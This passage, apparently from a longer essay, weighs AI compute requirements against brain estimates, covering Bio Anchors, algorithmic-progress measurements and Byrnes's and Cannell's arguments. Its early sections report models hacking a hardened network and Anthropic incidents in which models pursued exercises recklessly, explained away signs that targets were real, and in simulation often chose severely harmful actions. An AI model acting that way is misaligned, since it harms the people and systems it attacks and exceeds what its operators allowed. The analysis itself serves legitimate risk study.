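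Hong and colleagues found that models do better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. This may explain how one model can take over a hardened network but fail at planning a small study. A break-in is clearly defined because the intruder either controls the system or does not, and each failed attempt gives some information about what to try next. A model gets no similar feedback when its graph is cluttered or its experiment is badly set up.

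The same explanation partly supports the sceptic. A long criminal campaign involves many open-ended decisions, such as whom to attack, when to lie low and how to use what was stolen, and neither Zero Energy nor the Anthropic incidents tested a model on those. A person could make these decisions and leave the break-in to the model. The evidence so far establishes the more modest kind of danger that this debate began with, severe harm through misuse or misdirection, but not that AI can outwit every human institution without help.

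### Does it matter that the machine has no body?

The break-ins didn't require a body, because everything in a computer network can be reached through text commands. Some people doubt that a system without a body can be intelligent, since they think human understanding grows out of moving around and handling things, but the break-ins were possible whether or not they are right.

Having a body matters much more in biology. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but somebody has to carry it out, and written advice may leave out skills that scientists learn by practice. Anthropic's judgement about weapons therefore concerns how much the model could help a person. The model's lack of a body limits this danger but doesn't remove it, because the person can do the physical work.

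The limit may also weaken. The Hindustan Times article reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Because the robot was simulated, the score is weak evidence of whether the model could work in a real laboratory.

### Does it matter whether the machine is conscious?

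Whether any of these models is conscious is an open question, and an important one for how people ought to treat them. The results above would be the same either way, because AISI checked whether a model had gained control of a network.

Consciousness could still matter indirectly if some abilities depended on it. Someone might argue, for example, that only a conscious being can understand an unfamiliar problem well enough to solve it. In that case, either the Astra models are conscious or finding a way into Zero Energy didn't require that kind of understanding, and the network's owner would be equally at risk either way.

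The Anthropic incidents are evidence that a machine with no feelings could be dangerous even without a malicious user. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given. It attributes the harm to recklessness in pursuing the task and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Those models were trying to finish the exercise, with no malicious user and, as far as anyone could tell, no wish to do damage.

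## Does training need more computing than a brain, and what does that mean for forecasts?

GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost $429, but that excludes the cost of training the model. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 100,000 GPUs in a Texas data centre between 90 and 120 days. At $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for each GPU, that comes to between $540 million and $1 billion, enough to pay for one to two million attacks. People who tell the sceptic that AI needs far less computing than a brain are usually thinking of running a model, and training is a serious problem for their answer.

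### Five hundred lifetimes

A brain learns while it works, so the closest thing it has to a training run is growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, 30 years of brain activity comes to:

10^15 FLOP/s × 30 years × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds a year ≈ 10^24 FLOP

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced xAI's language model Grok 4. One brain would need 500 lifetimes, or nearly 16,000 years, to do that much computing.

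Newer models have probably used more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Many developers publish too little to calculate their models' figures directly, so Epoch AI infers some figures from benchmark scores. If each of Astra's GPUs sustained between 3 × 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s, which is typical of recent chips, its training took between 2 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

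The figure of 500 lifetimes depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, so Grok 4's training may have taken between 5 and 50,000 lifetimes of computing. If matching a brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers unlikely, one lifetime comes to 10^30 FLOP, far more than any company has used in training. Even so, training takes little computing compared with detailed brain simulation. At 10^22 FLOP/s, simulating 14 hours of a brain's electrical activity would take as much computing as all of Grok 4's training.

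A human lifetime's worth of computation, about 10^24 FLOP, has not proved to be a threshold for dangerous AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the training of GPT-3 in 2020 at about 10^23 FLOP. With fivefold growth each year, the largest training runs would have passed 10^24 by 2022. The models of that time could write fluently but were far from being able to take over a hardened network.

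Counting only the final run also understates the cost of AI. Developers first test many ideas on smaller models, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025. That is at least nine times the estimated cost of Astra's final run. Poleg uses Epoch's database in *The price of the frontier* to show that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023.

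Today's most dangerous AI systems probably took more computing to create than a brain performs in a lifetime. This limits who can build such a system, but several companies already have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a sum that also covers running its models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Moonshot does, others can use the model without paying to train it.

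### What evolution had already done

A model usually starts training with random parameters, whereas a baby is born with a brain that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. Grok 4 therefore had to learn during training some of what a child inherits through its genes. A fairer comparison might add part of evolution's computation to the brain's.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP, while Alexander's retrospective gives 10^45. Even the lower figure is 200 trillion times the total used to train Grok 4.

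But nematode worms did nearly all of that computation, and it's hard to see why a model learning to write code should have to repeat it. Models also get a head start, because engineers choose a network design that earlier research has shown to work and train it on text by people who had already worked out the ideas. For example, a model can process in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find. How much of evolution's computation to count towards the brain's training, and how much of this earlier human work to count towards the model's, is a matter of judgement.

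### Learning from fewer words

People learn language from far less text than models do, perhaps a ten-thousandth as much. Suppose Grok 4 read 10^13 words, using 5 × 10^13 FLOP per word. A brain that performs 10^24 FLOP while encountering 10^9 words uses 10^15 FLOP per word. The model then does a twentieth as much computation per word but needs 10,000 times as many words, which explains the factor of 500 in total computation.

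Vision probably doesn't explain why people need so few words, although it gives them far more raw data than the model gets. By the estimate given earlier, the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, or about 10^18 bits in 30 years of waking life. The model's 10^13 words take up about 5 × 10^14 bits when stored as ordinary text, so by this measure the person has received about 2,000 times more data. But much of what an eye sends repeats what it sent a moment before, and people born blind learn to speak and reason.

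Video games let us compare how fast people and machines learn from the same screen. A program called EfficientZero took a couple of hours per game to learn, for example, that the paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal. Cotra thought in 2022 that a person would grasp such facts in 15 to 60 seconds, at least a hundred times faster.

Slow learning matters most where examples are scarce. Hacking has plenty of examples, because the internet is full of code and descriptions of security flaws, and a company can build practice networks for a model to attack as often as needed. Running a criminal organisation for ten years would be harder to practise.

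### One training run, many workers

All the copies of a model need only one training run between them, while each person has to learn separately. Raising 500 human experts takes as much computation as training Grok 4 did.

Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies to write its operating system. If its training took about as much computation as Grok 4's, then divided among those copies it comes to about half of a human brain's lifetime computation per copy, and less with each additional copy. The model takes less computation to train per worker than a person only if each copy can do a person's work. Epoch's tests of the same generation of models showed that it can't yet do so in many office jobs.

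### Moravec's 2010 and Kurzweil's 2023

The earliest forecasts based on the brain left out training. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted that in about 2010 supercomputers would reach this speed and AI would match people. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he was nearly right about the hardware, which arrived by 2008. But AI in 2010 still could not reliably recognise objects in photographs.

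Moravec's number may not have been the problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to write at a normal speed, so a supercomputer of 2008 was fast enough to run it, leaving aside memory. But nobody could have created it in 2008. Even training GPT-3 at 10^13 FLOP/s would have taken more than 300 years, and nobody yet knew how to design such a network.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imagined Moravec defends the forecast by pointing out how fast computers improve. He says that even if he has underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, making up the difference would take only ten more years of progress. This is a good defence against errors in that estimate, but it doesn't help if the forecast leaves out something that takes much longer to supply than faster chips.

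Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would do this in 2023. Tegmark's figure for a $1,000 computer in 2015 was about 10^13, so computing per dollar would have had to grow by a factor of 2.6 a year to reach Kurzweil's figure by 2023. Epoch estimates that computing per dollar for AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. If that rate had applied from 2015, the 2023 computer would have fallen short by a factor of about 80. GPT-4 still came out in 2023, but it ran on data centres full of chips instead of a $1,000 machine. Kurzweil separately predicted human-level AI for 2029, and it is too early to judge that prediction.

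### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, was the first of these forecasts to focus mainly on training. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She started with a machine that takes roughly as much computing to run as a brain, drawing on Carlsmith's work for that figure. Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a machine, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing, which she adjusted upwards to a median of about 10^28. The evolution anchor assumes that training would have to repeat the computation of evolution.

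The neural-network anchors are between these two. They start from a network the size of a brain and use the experience of AI researchers to estimate how many rounds of practice it would need. After each round, the network finds out how well it did and adjusts its parameters. The total is:

FLOP per second of running × seconds per round × number of rounds

The length of a round makes an enormous difference. A network predicting the next word gets feedback about once a second. One that learns to run a company might have to wait a year to find out whether its plan worked. Cotra used short, medium and long rounds because she didn't know which kind transformative AI would need. (Another anchor took the number of parameters from the size of the genome.)

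The table shows how far apart the anchors are. The three rows for a brain-sized network are illustrative and use 10^15 FLOP/s and the 10^13 rounds that Yudkowsky mentions in his criticism of the report.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 |
| One human lifetime, with Cotra's adjustment | about 10^28 |
| Brain-sized network, one-second rounds | 10^28 |
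| Brain-sized network, one-hour rounds | 4 × 10^31 |
| Brain-sized network, one-year rounds | 3 × 10^35 |
| Evolution | about 10^41 |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them into one probability distribution. She then projected that chips would get cheaper, companies would spend more on training, and better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Her forecast is the date when companies can afford as much computing as training requires. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 explanation of the report, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

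In 2022 she moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so partly because she had set the bar too high. An AI that could only automate AI research might be enough, since it could then help to build the rest. Programming also offers quick feedback, which made shorter rounds look more plausible. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

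### Where the date went wrong

Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Alexander traces most of the error to one input. In Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of it, effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew 3.6-fold a year. According to a later review by John Crox, which used Epoch's data, the true figure was 10.7. Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She had said she spent the least time on that part, which she based mainly on one study of image classifiers.

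Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in nearly 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in less than 12. When Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's version, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The same growth rate can be used to place current AI on Cotra's scale. Six years at 10.7 times a year multiplies GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP by 1.5 million, so matching a leading 2026 model with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^29 FLOP. This is past the adjusted lifetime anchor and the one-second network, but a few hundred times short of the one-hour network. AI systems at this level can hack hardened networks and write operating systems, but they cannot yet replace most office workers.

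Alexander also reports that Cotra's dates barely change if you keep only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with rounds of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. With growth of 10.7 times a year, even a thousandfold error about the brain moves the forecast by less than three years, so a correct date would be weak evidence that the brain estimate was correct.

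### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors were the wrong place to start. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems reasonable because we know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

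Infobae estimates that 400,000 GPUs, with their cooling, would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. At the same rate per GPU, Astra's training run used roughly 630 to 840 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so the run took more than 100,000 lifetimes of energy, but between 200 and 1,000 lifetimes of computation. These estimates don't show which ratio is the better guide to what AI requires.

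Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He also argues that estimates of the computing required will tend to be too high if they are based on today's methods, because people rarely forget efficient methods and keep finding ones that need less computing.

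Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that they reduce the computing a task needs at a steady rate. If that amount halves every two or three years, somebody using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He found this unbelievable, because researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. Some advances make possible a task that no realistic amount of computing could have achieved before.

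The main reply came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. He argues that if companies will be able to afford a brain-sized network and a huge amount of practice by some date, then AI is likely by that date, whether or not anyone builds it that way. A cheaper method would only make AI arrive sooner. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he adds that Yudkowsky gives the impression that the report assumes AI will come from modern machine learning.

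This reply works better for the late end of the forecast than for the early end. Yudkowsky's claim that computing requirements tend to fall even supports it for the late end, since an overestimate is still an upper limit. But Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely, and anyone who used the model to rule out the 2020s would have been too relaxed.

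The rest of the argument remains unsettled. Alexander thinks progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected, and that the new kind of AI Yudkowsky anticipated hasn't appeared. But Yudkowsky had said that AI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody invented something better, and the first seems to be happening. Some critics of the retrospective think he deserves more credit, because models that reason at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, changed how computing turns into ability. Yudkowsky has also been wrong about dates, as he acknowledges in the dialogue. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

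### Less than 1% by 2043

Brain comparisons can also produce very late dates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten things that all have to happen, estimate the chance of each if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances to get 0.4%. Both worked with the technology, Ari Allyn-Feuer as director of AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders as an engineer at OpenAI.

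They give their lowest probability, 16%, to the step in which AI able to do a person's work costs less than $25 an hour to run. They estimate the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. They also estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expected chips to improve by at most a factor of about 100 in 15 years.

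The part about chips has held up fairly well. A hundredfold gain in 15 years is growth of 1.36 times a year, and Epoch's figure of 1.49 times a year would give a gain of about 400 times over the same period. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters far more. A recent high-end GPU does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and costs about $3 an hour, so 10^21 FLOP/s costs about $3 million an hour. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one GPU can do the same work for about $3 an hour.

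Existing systems are a more direct test than either estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, well under the $25 limit, for work that few people could do at all. No current model meets Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's full standard, which is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. But a system that does some expert work is already cheap enough, which would be surprising if human-level work generally took 10^20 FLOP/s or more.

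They also gave only a 40% chance that AI would learn faster than people, because people learn many skills by doing one thing after another for years. Training runs have been getting longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. But Astra trained for only three or four months, about a hundredth of the length of a 30-year upbringing. Companies replace years of experience with many machines practising at once, at least for skills that a computer can practise.

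Correcting these two steps raises the forecast but leaves it low. If the cost step were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%, and if the learning step were certain too, it would reach 6%. It would still be low because robots, chip production, regulation, war and other problems could cause delays, and because nobody might find the right algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but they think their list is fair because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Still, several of the obstacles they list would only delay AI, and if people had solved the harder steps by 2035, they would have eight years to get past the others.

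Their forecast is also of limited use to the sceptic, because their definition of transformative AI requires cheap robots and AI deployed across the economy. They say that cost would hardly matter for an AI that only had to do something exceptional and catastrophic once. The models that took over Zero Energy are dangerous even though they are far from transformative by this definition.

### Forecasts without the brain

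Some newer models still draw heavily on the brain comparisons. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, assumes that AI can automate more tasks as the computing power for training and running it grows. It credits this approach to Moravec and Cotra. Users who distrust biological estimates can enter their own figure for how much computing full automation requires. The model leaves out the supply of training data, and it treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to more computing power.

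Most prominent forecasts now rely on what AI systems can do. METR, the group investigating the Anthropic break-ins, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's coding results to estimate how much effective computing an AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Cotra's idea that a growing supply of computing meets a fixed requirement remains, but the requirement is no longer based on the brain.

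Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that if time horizons double every 170 days, models should complete month-long tasks 80% of the time after about four years, or between eight and nine doublings. By April 2026, the time horizons METR measured were doubling every four months. At that rate, the same number of doublings would take less than three years.

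Such forecasts can change a lot in a short time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked the forecasts of several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. By January 2026, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could take over programming had slipped to early 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo's to late 2029. In April, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because of METR's new figures and partly because the latest coding systems had impressed them. Most of METR's evidence is about programming, so a long time horizon there may be weak evidence of ability at the open-ended work that models still do badly.

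## How far below the brain could the computing requirement fall?

Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because algorithms improved faster than she expected. As algorithms improve, an ability that once took an enormous amount of computing soon takes much less. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less computing a developer needs each year to train an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the measure also counts better training data.

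### Measuring the rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures how good the algorithms and data are. Comparisons between models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

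The result depends heavily on k. One of Meta's three model families gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20. The full uncertainty range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, gets a much higher figure with a different method. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some level of ability with less computing than any earlier model, and tracks how fast that minimum fell. At a 60-fold drop per year, the computing that later developers need to match an existing ability halves every two months.

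Comparing just two models can give absurd estimates of how fast the computing requirement is falling. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much computing in training. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Epoch AI treats such cases as outliers. Its best guess is that the training computing needed for a given level of performance falls about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times.

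Some widely quoted figures are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7 times a year. Both rely on research from 2024, so they aren't new evidence that progress is slower.

### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. At $8 an hour for each chip, the training cost about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since written nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight GPUs, for $73.

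That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests how the savings might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual factors are rough guesses. Without the hardware, the gain is a hundredfold in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year, which is slower than most of the estimates above.

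Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with a newer OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many. The two took about the same amount of computing to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. From this, Epoch AI estimates progress of 2 to 5 times a year. The smaller model also takes less computing to run. At two FLOP per parameter, it needs at most 4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, while GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10^11.

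### Gains that appear only at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Even with published estimates for those they couldn't test, the total reduction at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

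They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolate this factor to 352 for the training runs of 2023. The second change was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. All the changes together cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3,360, and these two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

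A developer could train a larger Transformer each year, without improving the algorithm, and still seem to be making rapid algorithmic progress if someone compared the results with an LSTM's. A comparison with an ordinary Transformer would show no algorithmic improvement.

This finding needs confirmation at larger scale because the biggest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters. The 2024 study had also judged gains of this kind negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has mostly favoured large training runs and calls the evidence conclusive. Epoch AI gives it considerable weight but is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates so far.

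If the finding holds, people with little computing power have gained much less than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, while ten years of chip improvements would give a factor of 32.

Better data also explains some of the measured progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) points to AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates that progress is only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size are held fixed.

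### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model trains on the output of a large one, which is usually much easier than learning the same things from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, was a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much computing to train.

The 3% leaves out the computing that went into BERT itself. Anyone starting from nothing would have to train both models, which takes 3% more computing than training BERT alone. Distillation therefore reduces the computing needed for an ability only after somebody has trained a large model that has it, and it doesn't by itself produce abilities beyond those of the best large model. It also can't explain all the measured progress, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate and still found a factor of 6.

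Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason AI keeps getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of achieving a given test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. If the computation needed kept falling by a factor of 3 a year, work that takes Kimi K3.1 Pro 10^13 FLOP/s today would take about 10^11 FLOP/s in four years, which is a ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. But a trend of a few years doesn't show how far the requirement can fall.

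### Byrnes's gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes says he thinks 10^14 FLOP/s would be more than enough to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate is for three years after people learn how to build such an AI.

He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses and argues for lower numbers:

- **Spikes:** Carlsmith allows 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic spikes a second. Byrnes lowers the top of the range to 10^14, partly because many neurons have far fewer synapses than the large ones in the cortex.
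- **FLOP per spike:** Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. Byrnes uses 1, because in one model of dendrites that he finds plausible, the cell mostly does simple AND and OR operations on its inputs.
- **Copying the method instead of the cells:** Byrnes divides by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly, without simulating neurons.

This gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, so his figure of 10^14 includes a large safety margin. He says he has no justification for the last factor of 100, but he illustrates the kind of saving he means with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce the console perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, yet ordinary 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could already play the same games with small flaws.

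The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one PC with this card could run a human-level AI at human speed.

Other estimates are much higher. One critic thinks each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP/s instead of 1, because learning seems to depend on complicated chemistry inside the cell. That would bring the total to 10^17 FLOP/s. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a test that Byrnes considers much easier than his own. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could probably get human-level thought out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this because a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold the knowledge it would need.

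### A method nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that one gaming GPU could be enough to train such an AI as well as run it. He doesn't expect that AI to be a language model. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He believes these all use more or less the same learning method. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit in the genome. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex does, and no simulation based on them can do what it does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning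 method remains undiscovered.

One objection is that somebody would already have found a way to build AI with far less computing power, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases.

The cortex is good evidence that a machine could learn from far less experience than language models do, but weaker evidence about how much hardware it would need. It shows that a brain's worth of computing is enough, but the claim that this much computing fits on a gaming graphics card rests on Byrnes's interpretation of what synapses do. He says his estimate draws largely on his opinions about how the brain computes. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and build human-level AI by brute force instead.

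Rejecting all of this does little for the sceptic's case. The models that took over Zero Energy are language models, so dangerous AI doesn't depend on Byrnes's undiscovered method. If Byrnes is right, abilities like theirs could come to need far less computing power than they do now.

### Energy and algorithms

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficiency. The essay separates several kinds of efficiency, including how many operations a device gets from each joule of energy and how well its software suits the tasks that matter. Cannell says he does not directly address software, so his argument does not necessarily rule out a machine that does the same work with far less computing.

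Cannell's claim about energy doesn't set a floor on the FLOP/s requirement, because how far that requirement can fall depends on the number of operations. A brain could use almost the least possible energy for each operation and still do many more operations than a task requires, just as a car with an engine close to the physical limit of fuel efficiency can take a route ten times longer than necessary.

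Many people also dispute the claim about energy. Cannell argues that Landauer's limit covers only erasing a bit, while a synapse does something more like a multiplication with a graded signal, which takes far more energy, and moving signals along the brain's wiring takes more still. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects this analysis. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He points out that the nerves used to kick a leg use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. David Wolpert makes a similar point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), although he notes that some cellular processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient.

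Even if Cannell is right, a machine can use more power than a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost $2 an hour in electricity.

Cannell's claim matters more for what happens after machines match people. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if matching the brain uses up most of the possible gains in hardware, AI can't improve much further in a sudden burst. A reader replied that the important step is finding algorithms as capable as the brain's, which could happen before or after hardware reaches the brain's efficiency.

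### Memory bandwidth

Cannell's stronger objection to the gaming computer is that it would spend much of its time waiting for data, as CerebroSim's processors did. He says that GPUs in 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations a second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory.

If a program had to fetch one byte from memory for every FLOP, a model needing 10^14 FLOP/s would need 10^14 bytes a second, as much as 100 RTX 4090s can supply. Cannell thinks training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly because of memory.

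Byrnes replies that a machine doesn't need to fetch nearly that much. If a person's knowledge compresses to 10 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times a second. People also seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. For example, someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. A mind that searched its whole memory several times a second wouldn't need the reminder.

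This answer works less well with the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes later considered. The card could read that much data only ten times a second, and its memory holds only 24 gigabytes. If Cannell is right that compact storage takes more computation to read, a designer may not be able to have both a small memory and a low FLOP/s requirement.

Current models support the objection. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only about an eighth of an RTX 4090's FLOP/s to write at a normal speed, but it needs nearly 60 times the card's memory, even when compressed. Still, 1,000 of these cards together do less than 10^17 FLOP/s, about a twentieth of El Capitan's speed. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether human-level AI needs one gaming computer or a roomful of GPUs, and many companies could afford either.

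### Why nobody has proved a minimum

A proof that general intellectual work requires some minimum amount of computing would settle the question, but nobody has a useful one. The first difficulty is defining the task. Adding two 64-bit numbers has an exact definition, and it is easy to prove that a machine must read all 128 bits, because changing any one of them changes the answer. No such definition exists for running a business or breaking into an unfamiliar computer network.

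The proof would also have to cover every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Such a proof is usually much harder than finding a faster program, even for problems with exact definitions. Memory complicates the proof further, because a machine can work out answers in advance and look them up later. A minimum for FLOP/s would therefore have to account for how much the machine can store and what it learned in training.

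The lower limits that are easy to prove are too low to show how much computing power dangerous AI needs. If every pixel of a video might matter, a machine watching it live has to do at least one operation on each. For a million pixels at 30 frames a second, that is 3 × 10^7 operations a second. This is probably too much for Yudkowsky's 286, but it is about 30 million times less than Carlsmith's 10^15. Even this limit doesn't apply to a machine that hacks by typing commands, because it doesn't need to watch video.

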